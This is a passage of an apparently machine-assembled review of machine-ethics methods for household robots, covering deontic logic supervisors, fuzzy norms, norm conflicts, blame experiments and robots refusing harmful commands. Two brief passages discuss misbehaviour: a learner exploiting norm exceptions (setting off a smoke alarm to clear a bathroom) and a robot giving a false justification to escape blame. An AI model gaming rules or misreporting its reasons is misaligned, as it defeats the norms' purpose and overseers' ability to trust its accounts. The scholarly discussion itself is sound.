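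HERA can also represent uncertainty about what people value. The robot holds several models, each with a probability, and its belief that a principle permits an action is the total probability of the models in which it does. Lindner and colleagues use a deliberately absurd example in which a robot doesn't know whether baking a cake or killing three people is good. It starts out 50% sure that baking is permissible. After it sees someone praise a cake, this belief rises to 80% under double effect but stays at 50% under the utilitarian test, because killing might still be better. The utilitarian figure rises to 80% only after the robot also sees someone condemn a killing.

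Lindner and colleagues put HERA into a robot called IMMANUEL, which can identify the condition of a principle that an action violates. The main practical limit is that an engineer must build each causal model by hand. A household robot would need a model of every situation where it might do something wrong, including situations nobody has anticipated.

### Norms, exceptions and what counts as what

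Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its notation, $O(p)$ means "$p$ is obligatory", $F(p)$ means "$p$ is forbidden" and $P(p)$ means "$p$ is permitted". Forbidding something is the same as requiring its opposite, so $F(p)$ is equivalent to $O(\neg p)$. Norms can also have conditions. The household's ban is $F(\text{enter unannounced} \mid \text{occupied})$, where the part after the bar is the condition.

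Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, distinguish two kinds of permission. An action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, as when the bathroom is empty. It is strongly permitted if a norm explicitly allows it as an exception to a ban. They use defeasible deontic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. An engineer could use it to write the household's rules like this:

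- **A defeasible rule:** if the bathroom is occupied, the robot must not enter unannounced. This holds unless something overrides it.
- **A defeater:** if someone is struggling to breathe, the ban doesn't apply. The robot may then enter, but doesn't have to.
- **A stronger opposing rule:** if someone is struggling to breathe, the robot must enter. The engineer has to state that this rule takes priority over the ban.

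The defeater lifts the ban for the robot with the inhaler, so it can take the fastest route. It does the same as the robot with the penalty, but because of an exception that someone wrote down in advance and that covers only emergencies. Increasing the robot's reward for speed wouldn't widen the exception. If the engineer writes the ban as a strict rule instead, the exception has no effect.

Logicians disagree about whether the robot has then broken the ban. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) contrasts two readings. On the first, the ban still applies and the robot has violated it, though with good reason. On the second, the emergency creates an exception to the ban, so there is no violation. The choice of reading affects what the robot does next, because a robot that has violated a norm may owe somebody an apology.

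Norms also have to connect with what the robot's motors can do. The ban is on entering the bathroom, but the robot's commands are more like "drive forward two metres". Constitutive norms link the two by stating that one thing counts as another in a given context. In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing it, unless the person is the shop's manager. In the same way, driving forward counts as entering when the robot is at the bathroom door. If nobody has told the robot that reaching round the door with its arm also counts as entering, the ban doesn't stop it from doing so, even if the ban itself is sound.

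Contrary-to-duty obligations, which begin when the robot breaks another obligation, are harder to express. Engineers often write safety rules in linear temporal logic, which describes how events may unfold over time. A rule in this logic can state that the robot never enters an occupied bathroom. Once the robot has entered by mistake, the rule is false and gives no guidance about backing out. Neufeld and colleagues chose deontic logic partly because it can represent contrary-to-duty obligations.

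### Filtering actions before a learned policy chooses

Neufeld and colleagues used this logic to build a normative supervisor, a program that checks a robot's possible actions before the robot picks one. They tested it on an agent that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. The agent moves through a maze, gaining 10 points for each food pellet it eats and 500 for finishing, and losing one point with every move. Two ghosts wander at random. For a short time after the agent eats a special pellet, the ghosts are "scared", and it can eat them for 200 points each.

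The agent had learned its policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, purely from the game's score. Over 1,000 games without a supervisor, it won 90.9% and ate each ghost 0.87 times per game on average. The researchers then added the norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, which they call "vegan". The supervisor applies it on every move:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the moves available.
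2. It turns these into logical facts and adds the constitutive norms that apply at that moment. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two squares to the north. Moving north counts as eating the ghost, because the ghost might step into the same square.
3. A theorem prover works out what follows. Since eating ghosts is forbidden and moving north counts as eating one, moving north is forbidden.
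4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves. If a norm makes a move obligatory, it keeps that move.
5. The learned policy chooses the highest-scoring move among those that remain.

The supervisor is cautious, since it treats a move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as if it certainly would.

The robot fetching the glasses could work in the same way, with a policy learned from delivery times alone and a supervisor to enforce the ban. If the household later decides that the robot shouldn't knock after ten at night, someone adds a norm and the robot goes around instead that same evening. When engineers build norms into the learning process, they have to retrain the policy from scratch after every such change. The supervisor also logs violations and the norms involved. Neufeld and colleagues describe the supervisor as forcing an amoral agent to act as a moral one might in certain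 contexts, and they don't claim that this makes the robot a moral agent.

Obligations also partly answer Anderson and Anderson's complaint that a robot which only checks whether actions are acceptable won't set out to help anyone. A norm can require the robot to offer help, as well as stop it from doing harm. But the robot will help only in the circumstances the norm describes.

A more serious weakness is that the supervisor checks only one move at a time. Pac-Man can make a series of permissible moves into a corridor where scared ghosts close in from both sides and every remaining move counts as eating one. Neufeld and colleagues confirmed from their logs that the violations in their tests were unavoidable. Presumably they had become unavoidable by the time they happened, since an agent that looked further ahead might have stayed out of the corridor.

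Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, brings the supervisor in earlier, during training. Whenever the theorem prover finds a norm violation, the learner receives a punishment, so it can learn to avoid situations that lead to violations. Neufeld reports that this works whatever the size of the punishment, because the method keeps the ethical objective separate from the task score.

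### Limits on a whole course of action

Makarova and Abbas apply the limit to the whole policy instead of to single moves. Their constraints have the form "with probability at least $\lambda$, the robot reaches the goal and avoids the hazard until then". They treat the problem as a Markov decision process, a model of choice over time with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. They look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the constraint.

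The algorithm begins with a policy that already satisfies the constraint. It visits each state in turn and calculates the probability of satisfying the constraint after each available action. It discards the actions whose probability is below $\lambda$. Among the rest, it finds the one with the highest expected reward and switches to it if that improves the policy. It stops when no single change improves the policy.

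Makarova and Abbas prove that this algorithm always ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and can't be improved by any single permissible change. But it can miss a better policy that requires several changes at once. This happened in a model of a robot crossing a grid of six states, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard with a probability of at least 85%. Makarova and Abbas then let the algorithm sometimes pick a permissible action at random, even if that made the policy temporarily worse. At the best setting, 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

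These problems have only four and six states, so the researchers could check every policy by brute force. A real household has far too many states for that. Their method also doesn't yet handle conflicts between norms. A probabilistic constraint is a weaker limit than a flat ban, since it accepts up to a 15% chance of failure in the grid example.

Alcaraz addresses a different gap, which is that people often disagree about whether a norm applies. His system, π-NoCCHIO, is named after Pinocchio, whom Jiminy Cricket advises. In it, a reinforcement learner does whatever brings a reward unless its advisers advise otherwise. The advisers represent stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police.

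For each norm, the advisers offer arguments based on the current facts, and these arguments can attack one another. In the house with the glasses, the user's adviser might argue that the ban on entering doesn't apply because someone in the bathroom has called for help. Another adviser might reply that the voice came from the television, which would restore the ban. The system works out which arguments survive, and therefore which norms apply. It then turns any violations into a numerical signal that trains the learner. Alcaraz objects to his own earlier system, which let ethical judgements be traded off against the task, because he thinks complying with norms is an obligation rather than a negotiable preference.

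He tested π-NoCCHIO on a simulated autonomous taxi. The thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts exceptions to norms from records of behaviour, so engineers don't have to write every exception by hand.

Exceptions allow what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which a learner exploits the norms instead of following their purpose. Suppose a robot is banned from entering a bathroom only while someone is inside. It could set off the smoke alarm, wait for the person to run out, and then drive through without violating the norm. Waiting for the person to finish would also end the ban, but nobody would object to that. Alcaraz's test cases therefore vary whether the agent itself defeats the norm and whether it had a fully compliant way to reach its goal. He rejects the suggestion that people should just write norms more carefully, because programmers have often overlooked conceptual flaws in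 their software. This is a fair point, and it counts against any view that relies on a list of limits, because a learner that looks for the highest reward within the rules will also look for gaps in them.

### Rules with degrees

Some norms use words that have no sharp boundary. SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, contain many such words. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses an example from earlier work, a rule for a healthcare robot. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should do so unless she is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. If she is "highly distressed", however, it should open them anyway.

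Assadi and Inverardi argue that chains of "unless" are ambiguous in logic, and rewrite the rule with "if" and "else":

- If the user is dressed, open the curtains.
- Else, if she is not highly distressed, leave them closed.
- Else, open them.

The robot still has to decide what counts as dressed and as highly distressed. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic for this, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The user gives each type of garment a value and sets a threshold, here 0.8. A top is worth 0.4 and trousers 0.5, so she counts as dressed with a total of 0.9. One sock and a hat total 0.23, which is too low for her to count as dressed.

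The robot estimates her distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It calculates how strongly each reading belongs to categories such as "medium" and "high". A table of rules assigns low, medium or high distress (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8) to each combination of categories, and the robot averages these values, giving more weight to the combinations that best fit her readings. In the worked example the result is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if she is undressed.

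This is a worked example, not an experiment, and some of its numbers look doubtful. For a 40-year-old, the heart rate boundaries are 90, 153 and 180 beats a minute, which are 50%, 85% and 100% of 220 minus her age, a common rule of thumb for exercise. The robot would class a heart rate of 120 as medium, even though someone with that rate while sitting in a chair may well be distressed.

The decision is also less graded than the fuzzy logic behind it. Assadi and Inverardi write that their method balances privacy against the user's wishes and health. But once the user counts as undressed, the robot treats a missing shirt the same as full nudity, and in both cases it opens the curtains if her distress level is above 0.6. The robot uses fuzzy logic to judge whether an exception to the privacy rule applies, but the rule still limits its options.

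### When every option breaks a norm

The most damaging objection to this view is that the filter sometimes removes every option. Suppose the user is in the bathroom and doesn't answer when the robot knocks. One norm forbids the robot to enter without her permission. Another, from her doctor, requires it to check on her if she doesn't respond, which it can do only by going in. Since entering and staying outside each break a norm, a robot that can choose only permissible actions has none to choose, and it stays outside by default.

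**Priority orders.** The household can rank the norms in advance. If checking on her ranks above privacy, the robot goes in. This settles the case, but a strict ranking works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Leaving the garage always involves some risk, so the car never leaves. Similarly, if the household's highest norm is to leave no emergency unchecked, the robot goes in the first time she fails to reply, because any silence might mean that she has fallen.

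Neufeld and colleagues therefore loosen the ranking. They score a policy's compliance with each norm from 0 to 1 and multiply each score by $b^{w}$, where $w$ is higher for more important norms. They then add up the weighted scores and a task score of at most 1. A very large $b$ makes the ranking almost strict, while a small $b$ lets a big improvement on a minor norm make up for a slight decline on a major one. The table applies this method to two habits the robot might have, using invented compliance scores. Checking has $w = 2$, privacy has $w = 1$, and the table omits the task score.

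| Habit | Checking | Privacy | Total, $b = 10$ | Total, $b = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go in at the first silence | 1.00 | 0.20 | 102 | **10,020** |
| Knock again, wait a minute, then go in | 0.97 | 0.90 | **106** | 9,790 |

With $b = 10$ the robot knocks again first, which seems more sensible.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the idea in Pac-Man by adding a higher-priority norm that conflicts with the vegan one: the agent must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The agent trained with the better of two learning methods failed to eat a ghost in time in about 4% of games. It ate 1.03 ghosts per game on average, close to the minimum of one that the stronger norm requires, while an agent trained without norms ate about 3.6. The agent trained with the other method won only 18% of its games. In a further test, the agent had a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for a turn after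 eating a ghost. With the weaker method, it won 77% of its games and always stood still when required.

These are good results for a difficult set of norms, but the norms no longer rule out any action, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks they should limit the agent's options. The agent follows them because it lost points for violations during training, and the researchers searched for penalties that produced the behaviour they wanted.

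**Least violation.** The 2022 supervisor keeps the filter and adds a fallback. When no move complies with the norms, it scores each move by the number of norms satisfied minus the number overridden, and keeps the highest-scoring moves. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wrote about conflicting commands in the Vedas.

At the bathroom door this gives a tie. Going in satisfies the duty to check but overrides the ban, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0, and staying out also scores 0. The supervisor then leaves the choice to the learned policy, which selects only for speed. If the robot happens to be fetching the glasses, it goes in because the bathroom is a short cut. That may be the right action, but the reason for it is unrelated to the woman inside. The count also depends on how somebody wrote the norms. If the household splits its privacy norm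 into one about entering and one about looking, staying out wins by two norms to one.

**Graded compliance.** On Assadi and Inverardi's approach, the robot would estimate how much danger the person is in, perhaps from the length of the silence or a thud. With a threshold of 0.6, it stays out if the estimate is 0.5 and goes in if it is 0.65. This is closer to how a considerate person would decide, because a few seconds of silence and a loud fall call for different responses. The method turns the dilemma into a rule with an exception. It doesn't help with unexpected dilemmas, because somebody must first foresee the conflict and decide how much danger justifies an intrusion.

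Lindner and colleagues suggest that when its principles conflict, a robot can hesitate and ask people what they think is right. Whether it would ask in this case depends on a detail of the causal model. Suppose the intrusion scores −1 and finding her scores 5. If the engineer models the intrusion and the discovery as two separate effects of opening the door, all three principles permit going in, so the robot doesn't ask anyone. But the engineer could also reasonably say that the robot finds her by seeing her undressed. The intrusion is then the means of finding her, which double effect forbids, so the principles conflict and the robot phones her daughter.

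The person best placed to waive the ban isn't answering, and her daughter may take ten minutes to pick up the phone. Until she does, the robot stays out, which is one of the two options it was meant to be choosing between. Tolmeijer and colleagues raised the same problem about keeping machines out of contested decisions. Handing the decision to a person works well when waiting does little harm, as with Mr Smith's exercises. When waiting could be fatal, someone has to decide beforehand what the robot will do until a person answers.

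## Norm competence: acting as a community expects and answering for it

When the user doesn't answer from the bathroom, the robot breaks a norm whether it goes in or stays outside. The user may be annoyed if it walks in and finds her safely in the shower, but her daughter will be angry if it waits while her mother lies on the floor. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz build their view of ethical decision making around such complaints. They consider a choice ethical because it is guided by norms that other people actually hold the agent to. The agent must therefore be able to explain and justify its actions to those people, and to refuse when somebody tells it to do something wrong.

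### Why answering is part of the choice

Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), start from the fact that people can't meet all their obligations, because human norms conflict and individuals can do little about it. People cope by looking for reasons why it is acceptable to keep one obligation and drop another, and they give the same reasons to anyone who blames them. On this account, a justification contains the reasons behind the agent's decision and is not just a report put together afterwards.

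Here the view has an advantage over a bare score or filter. If speed broke the tie at the bathroom door, as it would under Neufeld's supervisor, the robot might go in and save the woman's life. But if she asked why it came in, the only true answer would be that the bathroom was a shortcut. Most people would find that answer alarming, because it means the robot would have left her there if the other route had been quicker.

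Blame can also teach the offender, according to Malle and Scheutz, because it gives reasons not to repeat the offence. It can regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot takes the complaint into account when it next chooses how to act.

### Five elements of moral competence

Malle said in an interview with Brown University (2014) that moral competence involves several capacities besides "doing the right thing", which is how people usually think of it. Malle and Scheutz list five elements of moral competence in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* The examples in the table apply them to the robot at the bathroom door.

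| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| A system of norms | The robot holds both the ban on entering and the duty to check on the user |
| A moral vocabulary | It has concepts and words such as "forbidden", "on purpose" and "sorry" |
| Moral cognition and affect | It notices when someone breaks a norm and works out how much blame they deserve |
| Moral decision making and action | It uses the norms to choose whether to go in |
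| Moral communication | It explains itself to the user, or objects if a visitor tells it to barge in |

Malle and Scheutz present a later version of the framework in *Learning How to Behave*, where they treat norms and vocabulary as the constituents of competence and the other elements as activities.

Judging blame requires judging intent as well as recognising a broken norm. In one example, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about 75% of people consider this intentional. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, she clearly meant to take it. If they learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, it looks like an accident. A robot that judges people would also have to revise its view when it learns facts like these.

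The robot would need the same distinction to explain its own actions. The user will expect a reason that justifies the intrusion if the robot went in deliberately because she didn't reply. If its sensor missed her, she will expect a cause that excuses the intrusion, and may also ask what the robot could have done to prevent the mistake.

Malle and Scheutz think a robot needs little inner life to be moral. They cite research suggesting that most people take free will to mean only the ability to choose and act without much obstruction, which a robot could have. They also reject the claim that a moral robot must feel the pain of others. Someone can feel other people's pain and still wrongly treat them badly, so they judge an agent by whether it acts to reduce the pain. Emotion matters more in communication. A robot that coldly remarks that a man deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting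 a child in the face could upset its listener, because people expect the tone of a criticism to fit the offence.

A robot could also have only some of the elements. If it reliably detected violations, people might trust it as a security monitor long before they trusted it to make decisions. Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have norms and at least one other element.

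In their account, moral decisions differ from others only in that "action selection is guided and constrained by a system of moral norms". The view is therefore distinctive mostly in how they think that system works and in what the robot can say about it.

### How entering a room changes the norms

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, propose that people store norms in a structured form, that context activates them, and that people learn and update them continuously. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, which Malle and Scheutz wrote with Paul Bello, develops this into a design for robots. A social norm, in the sense of an instruction that people both follow and demand of each other, links an action $A$ to a context $C$. The robot represents the link as a number

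$$\mathbb{D}(A,C)\in[0,1]$$

where 0 means forbidden, 0.5 optional and 1 required. The numbers in between represent weaker demands, such as "frowned upon" or "suggested". A confidence interval around the number represents how widely people follow the norm.

The norms form a network. Each node is an instruction, and the link between two nodes is the probability that both are active in the same context. When the researchers showed people a picture of a library and asked what one should do there, many people named the same core norms. Across various everyday scenes, the share of people who named a norm fell from 94% for the most common to 21% for the eighth. People also tended to mention the common norms first.

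Suppose the robot is looking for the glasses and moves from the hall to the bathroom. The table uses invented values to show how its norms might change.

| Action | Hall | Bathroom, occupied | Bathroom, someone calling for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive in without knocking | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Point the camera at the person | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Play the radio | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The robot can do the same things in each column, but the household demands different things of it. The norms' order of importance also changes. Privacy comes before speed when the bathroom is occupied, and safety comes before privacy when someone calls for help. Malle and Scheutz describe the hierarchy of norms as flexible because each context activates some norms and slightly rearranges their priority.

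To use such a network, the robot has to recognise its context from the room, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and its own role. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes two ways to get from these cues to norms. The robot could gather cues until one context seems most likely, and then activate all the norms for that context. Or single features could activate their own norms, so that a closed door activates "knock" and a sleeping person activates "be quiet". The robot would then never have to decide what kind of situation it was in. It would rely on the features of a setting, such as a bathroom, normally occurring together.

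Malle, Bello and Scheutz thought in 2019 that artificial agents could not recognise relations, such as which person in which role is doing what. Models that interpret images have improved a great deal since then, so this is probably the most dated part of their account.

Learning the norms is a separate difficulty. Robots could learn from instructions, from what people do, from how those actions burden them or benefit others, and from approval and disapproval, but each source has gaps. A robot that watches people queue for coffee and add milk to it can't see directly that only the queueing is a norm. One clue is that people queue even though everyone would prefer to be served at once. Prohibitions are harder to observe, because someone who obeys one usually does nothing visible. A robot could live in a house for months and never notice that nobody walks in on anyone else. People also rarely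 praise each other for ordinary good behaviour, so approval doesn't teach a robot much about what it must do. Malle and his co-authors therefore recommend giving the robot a starting set of norms, which it then updates by watching people, taking instructions and asking for advice when necessary.

They also want the robot to be able to state its norms. A robot that only copied the household's behaviour might avoid the occupied bathroom every night, but it couldn't tell whether it was following a norm or a habit. It would have no representation of the ban on entering or the duty to check on the user, so it couldn't recognise that the two conflict. If she asked why it had stayed outside, it could only say that this was the best action in that context.

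### A system that keeps a record for its own defence

Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015), in *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, present a system that detects some norm violations, consults an ethical reasoner in dilemmas, and keeps a trace of its actions from which it can produce justifications. Scheutz and Malle had sketched the mechanism the year before, as an extension to the part of their robot software that carries out action scripts. A script is a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. If the goal is to check on the user in the bathroom, the mechanism would work like this:

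1. The script starts with a list of actions that are impermissible in the present context. Entering without permission is on the list.
2. The system checks each action in the script against the list.
3. If it finds a match, it looks for a permissible alternative, and it may ask the planner for a completely new plan. The robot might knock again or ring the user's phone.
4. If there is no alternative, the system consults the moral reasoner, which considers whether leaving the action undone would be morally worse than doing it.
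5. If the reasoner recommends an override, the robot goes in. Otherwise the script fails and the robot stays outside.
6. Throughout, the system records what it did, where it looked for alternatives, and where the reasoner proposed an override.

After an override, the forbidden action stays on the list. The robot therefore treats going in as a justified violation of the ban, the first of the two readings Alcaraz distinguished, and not as an exception to it. It can explain the violation to the user from its record, which shows that it knocked twice, got no reply, found no other way to check on her, and went in.

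The sketch also allows a list of impermissible states. Telling a care robot that the patient must not become dehydrated is easier than listing every action or omission that could cause dehydration. But the robot then has to work out whether any state it aims for implies an impermissible one. This logical reasoning may never finish, and in 2014 Scheutz and Malle didn't know how best to limit it.

Their main example is a dilemma about medicine. A largely immobile patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks a care robot for pain medication. The robot must get permission from a remote supervisor before it gives any medicine, but the connection is down. It knows that the medicine would be harmless. Two of its rules are

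$$\neg\text{permission}\rightarrow O(\neg\text{give})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{pain}\rightarrow O(\text{give})$$

with $O$ again for "obligatory". Since the patient is in pain and the robot has no permission, it must both give the medicine and not give it.

Scheutz and Malle suggest a solution based on Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot can't reach the supervisor, so its duty to get permission lapses. They then let it drop the ban on giving medicine without permission as well, and have it record this reasoning for the supervisor. But dropping the ban doesn't follow from the principle, because the robot is able to withhold the medicine. Whoever wrote the ban may even have had in mind a robot with access to drugs and nobody to ask. The record would let the supervisor find the faulty step and correct it.

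The 2014 paper reports changes to the software, which Scheutz and Malle call their "very first steps", but no trials. It also doesn't specify how the moral reasoner would compare a violation with the harm of doing nothing, although that comparison settles the hardest cases. Scheutz and colleagues likewise call the 2015 system a "first attempt". The main contribution of this work is an order of steps that gives moral reasoning a definite place in a robot's control software. It doesn't show that such a robot resolves dilemmas well, or that people accept its justifications.

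### Whom people blame for a sacrifice

If a robot should meet the standard people hold it to, researchers can investigate that standard by asking people. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, made what they describe as the first comparison of moral judgements about humans and robots. In two online experiments, a total of 316 participants considered a dilemma in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from a robot than from a human, and blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They generally thought the human was allowed to make the sacrifice, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

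In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues followed this up with three larger experiments. In their story, a train with no brakes is carrying four miners towards a wall. A repairman, a robot or an artificial intelligence can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner who can't hear it coming. Each participant read about one agent that either switched the train or didn't, and rated its blame on a scale from "none at all" to "the most blame possible". Most participants also saw drawings, which showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid.

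The table gives the average blame in the first experiment (633 participants) and the third (423 participants). In the third, the agent saves the four by dropping a cart onto the track.

| Experiment | Agent | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, neutral wording | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, neutral wording | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
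| Third, text only | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with a drawing | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with a drawing | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

These results suggest that people blame a human mostly for acting, but blame a mechanical robot about equally for acting and not acting, or slightly more for not acting. The effect is fragile, since in the first experiment it disappeared when the story said that the agent directed the train "toward the single miner". The humanoid robot, like the human, received more blame for acting, even though the two robots' stories were worded identically.

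The second experiment was the largest, with 941 participants, and it failed to replicate the effect. Participants blamed every kind of agent more for acting, by 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot. The evidence from the third experiment is also borderline. With drawings, the difference between human and robot had a *p* value of .08, above the usual cut-off of .05. For the text-only version, the researchers report .031, but that appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test of the same statistic gives about .06. Across the three experiments, between 23% and 35.5% of participants refused to accept that a machine can be blamed.

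Other researchers have found related differences, though not consistently. In *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?*, participants rated the sacrifice as more permissible than inaction for both a humanoid robot and an automated system. That fits the 2015 result but not the idea that people judge humanoid robots as they judge humans. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites an experiment by Komatsu and colleagues in which neither the kind of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people thought the choice was.

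People don't always blame humans more for acting than for not acting. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people judged a story about whether to launch a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. They blamed a human pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and blamed artificial agents about equally for either. Perhaps people expect a pilot to carry out a mission and a repairman not to kill anyone, but have no such settled expectations of a machine.

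One explanation is that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) draws this conclusion from more than 80 randomised experiments. Even so, people don't always want robots to save the greatest number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants and a web survey of about 19,000 people, using a rescue in which doing nothing wasn't an option. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved the two people who had caused the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* adds that people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

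According to the same paper, people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision from a machine, even when the circumstances and results are identical. Yet they allow both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy.

In all these studies, people judge imaginary cases, mostly about life and death, so the results offer little direct guidance on everyday tasks such as helping someone in the bathroom or serving breakfast. They still matter for the design of a norm network. If people let a human nurse do something they forbid a robot to do, a robot that learns its norms by watching human nurses will learn some of them wrongly. It needs to know what people demand of robots in its role, and the experiments suggest that this can vary with wording and with the robot's appearance.

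### Robots that refuse

A robot that answers to a community will sometimes have to refuse a member's request and choose what reason to give. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), give the example of Alice, who tells a robot to bring her Bob's backpack so she can try to guess his laptop password. The robot's arms are too weak to carry the backpack. If it gives only that reason, Alice may conclude that a stronger robot would have helped her, but if it says only that breaking into the laptop is wrong, she may think it could have carried the backpack.

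To find out which refusal people prefer, the researchers showed videos to 97 American participants. In each video, a person tells a small Nao robot to push a cup onto the sleeping Gabby, drop it on her or throw it at her. The researchers varied how difficult the command was by changing the action, and how wrong it was by changing what was in the cup (nothing, water or hot coffee). Each participant saw three of the nine combinations and chose among four refusals each time, which gave 291 choices.

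| What the robot mentioned | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Only that the action would be wrong | 132 |
| That it would be wrong and might fail | 126 |
| Only that it might fail | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

In 258 of the 291 choices, or about 89%, participants wanted the robot to give the moral reason. They were almost evenly divided on whether it should also mention its limited abilities, and neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the task made a difference. Some who wanted only the moral reason felt that the practical one weakened it. One wrote that the robot's ability to throw things shouldn't decide whether it throws liquid on "unsuspecting persons". Others thought adding the practical reason would discourage people from asking again.

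The result is clear, but the study tested only easy cases. Participants rated even the command with the empty cup as fairly wrong (4.7 out of 7 on average), so the study doesn't show how they would react if a robot refused something they considered acceptable. The researchers had also told them in advance what the robot could do, which made the practical reason less informative. The study measured which refusal participants liked, but not whether any refusal changed what they did.

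Hanson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Malle and Phillips in which robots faced moral dilemmas and then explained their choices. Justifications based on moral principles preserved trust and reduced blame, while accurate explanations of what caused the choices did not. Hanson and colleagues also cite evidence that people like a robot less if the politeness of its refusal doesn't match the seriousness of the request. Mott and Williams (2023) asked people to analyse written scenarios and found that reactions to a robot that confronts a norm violation depend on situational and psychological factors.

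### Expected is not the same as right

A philosopher could accept these findings and still object that blame shows only what people expect, which may not be what is right. The drawings in the mining experiments illustrate the objection. If average blame set the standard, whether a robot should sacrifice one miner to save four could depend on whether it had a face, even though the four miners are in the same danger whatever the robot looks like.

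Malle and Scheutz anticipate part of this. They write that their framework lists the capacities ordinary people expect of each other, and does not determine what "true" moral competence is. Scheutz and Malle, writing about robots that could take or save lives, say that such experiments can inform the requirements a robot must meet for its actions to be as acceptable to humans as possible. On this reading, the experiments support a claim about acceptance. Acceptance is a reasonable aim for a household robot, because people will switch off a robot whose conduct they can't accept, however good its reasons are.

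But if the framework describes only what people will accept, it can't also be what makes the robot's choice ethical. Defenders of the view could give a fuller answer by appealing to the demand that robots justify their actions. A slider rating is a first reaction from someone who hasn't heard the robot's reasons. If the robot gives them, people can examine them and change their minds. The user may be furious that the robot came in, then hear that she hadn't answered for two minutes and decide that she would want it to do the same again. She might also tell it that she always has the radio on in the shower and can't hear a knock, and the robot could change its norm accordingly.

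This makes the standard depend on reasons that survive discussion, which is better than relying on first reactions. But a robot that is good at reducing blame could use that skill to escape blame it deserves. It might enter to save time and then tell the user that it was worried about her. The trace of actions it recorded at the time offers some protection, because she or an engineer can compare it with the reason the robot gives. The robot's story is hard to believe if the trace shows that it never knocked. Even if the trace supports the story, the household still has to decide whether concern was a good enough reason to go in, and the household's norms may be poor or in conflict.

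## The view that people, not robots, make the ethical decisions

On another view of ethical decision making, people made the ethical decision in the bathroom example and the robot only selected an action. The user's doctor and household supplied the two norms, and an engineer decided how the robot should compare them. The robot may be able to explain why it went in, but all its reasons came from these people.

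Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, supports this view with an example from Deborah Johnson, who writes on computer ethics. A landmine may explode far from its makers, but it is there only because people designed, built and buried it, so they are morally responsible for the explosion. If they replace it with a device that assesses its surroundings before exploding, people still write the rules for that assessment.

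Sharkey also cites Hew, who argues that a machine deserves moral praise only if its rules, and the mechanisms that supply them, don't come entirely from people. Hew thinks no foreseeable machine will meet this condition, even one that learns, because people write the learning rules too.

Children also get their norms from other people, but we can hold them responsible when they grow up because adults can reject what their parents taught them. Matthias, another critic whom Sharkey cites, argues that soldiers can likewise refuse an immoral command, whereas a program that checks commands against stored rules can't question the rules. A household robot might refuse to spy on the user, but only because somebody gave it a norm against spying.

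### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Much of the dispute relies on terms from the philosopher James Moor, who distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in 2006. The last column of the table applies these terms to the robot fetching the glasses.

| Kind | Description | Moor's example | Household case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions affect people in ethically important ways | Robot camel jockeys, which reduced the use of enslaved boys as riders | It drives into the occupied bathroom |
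| Implicit ethical agent | Its design makes it behave well | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | Its map shows the bathroom as a solid wall |
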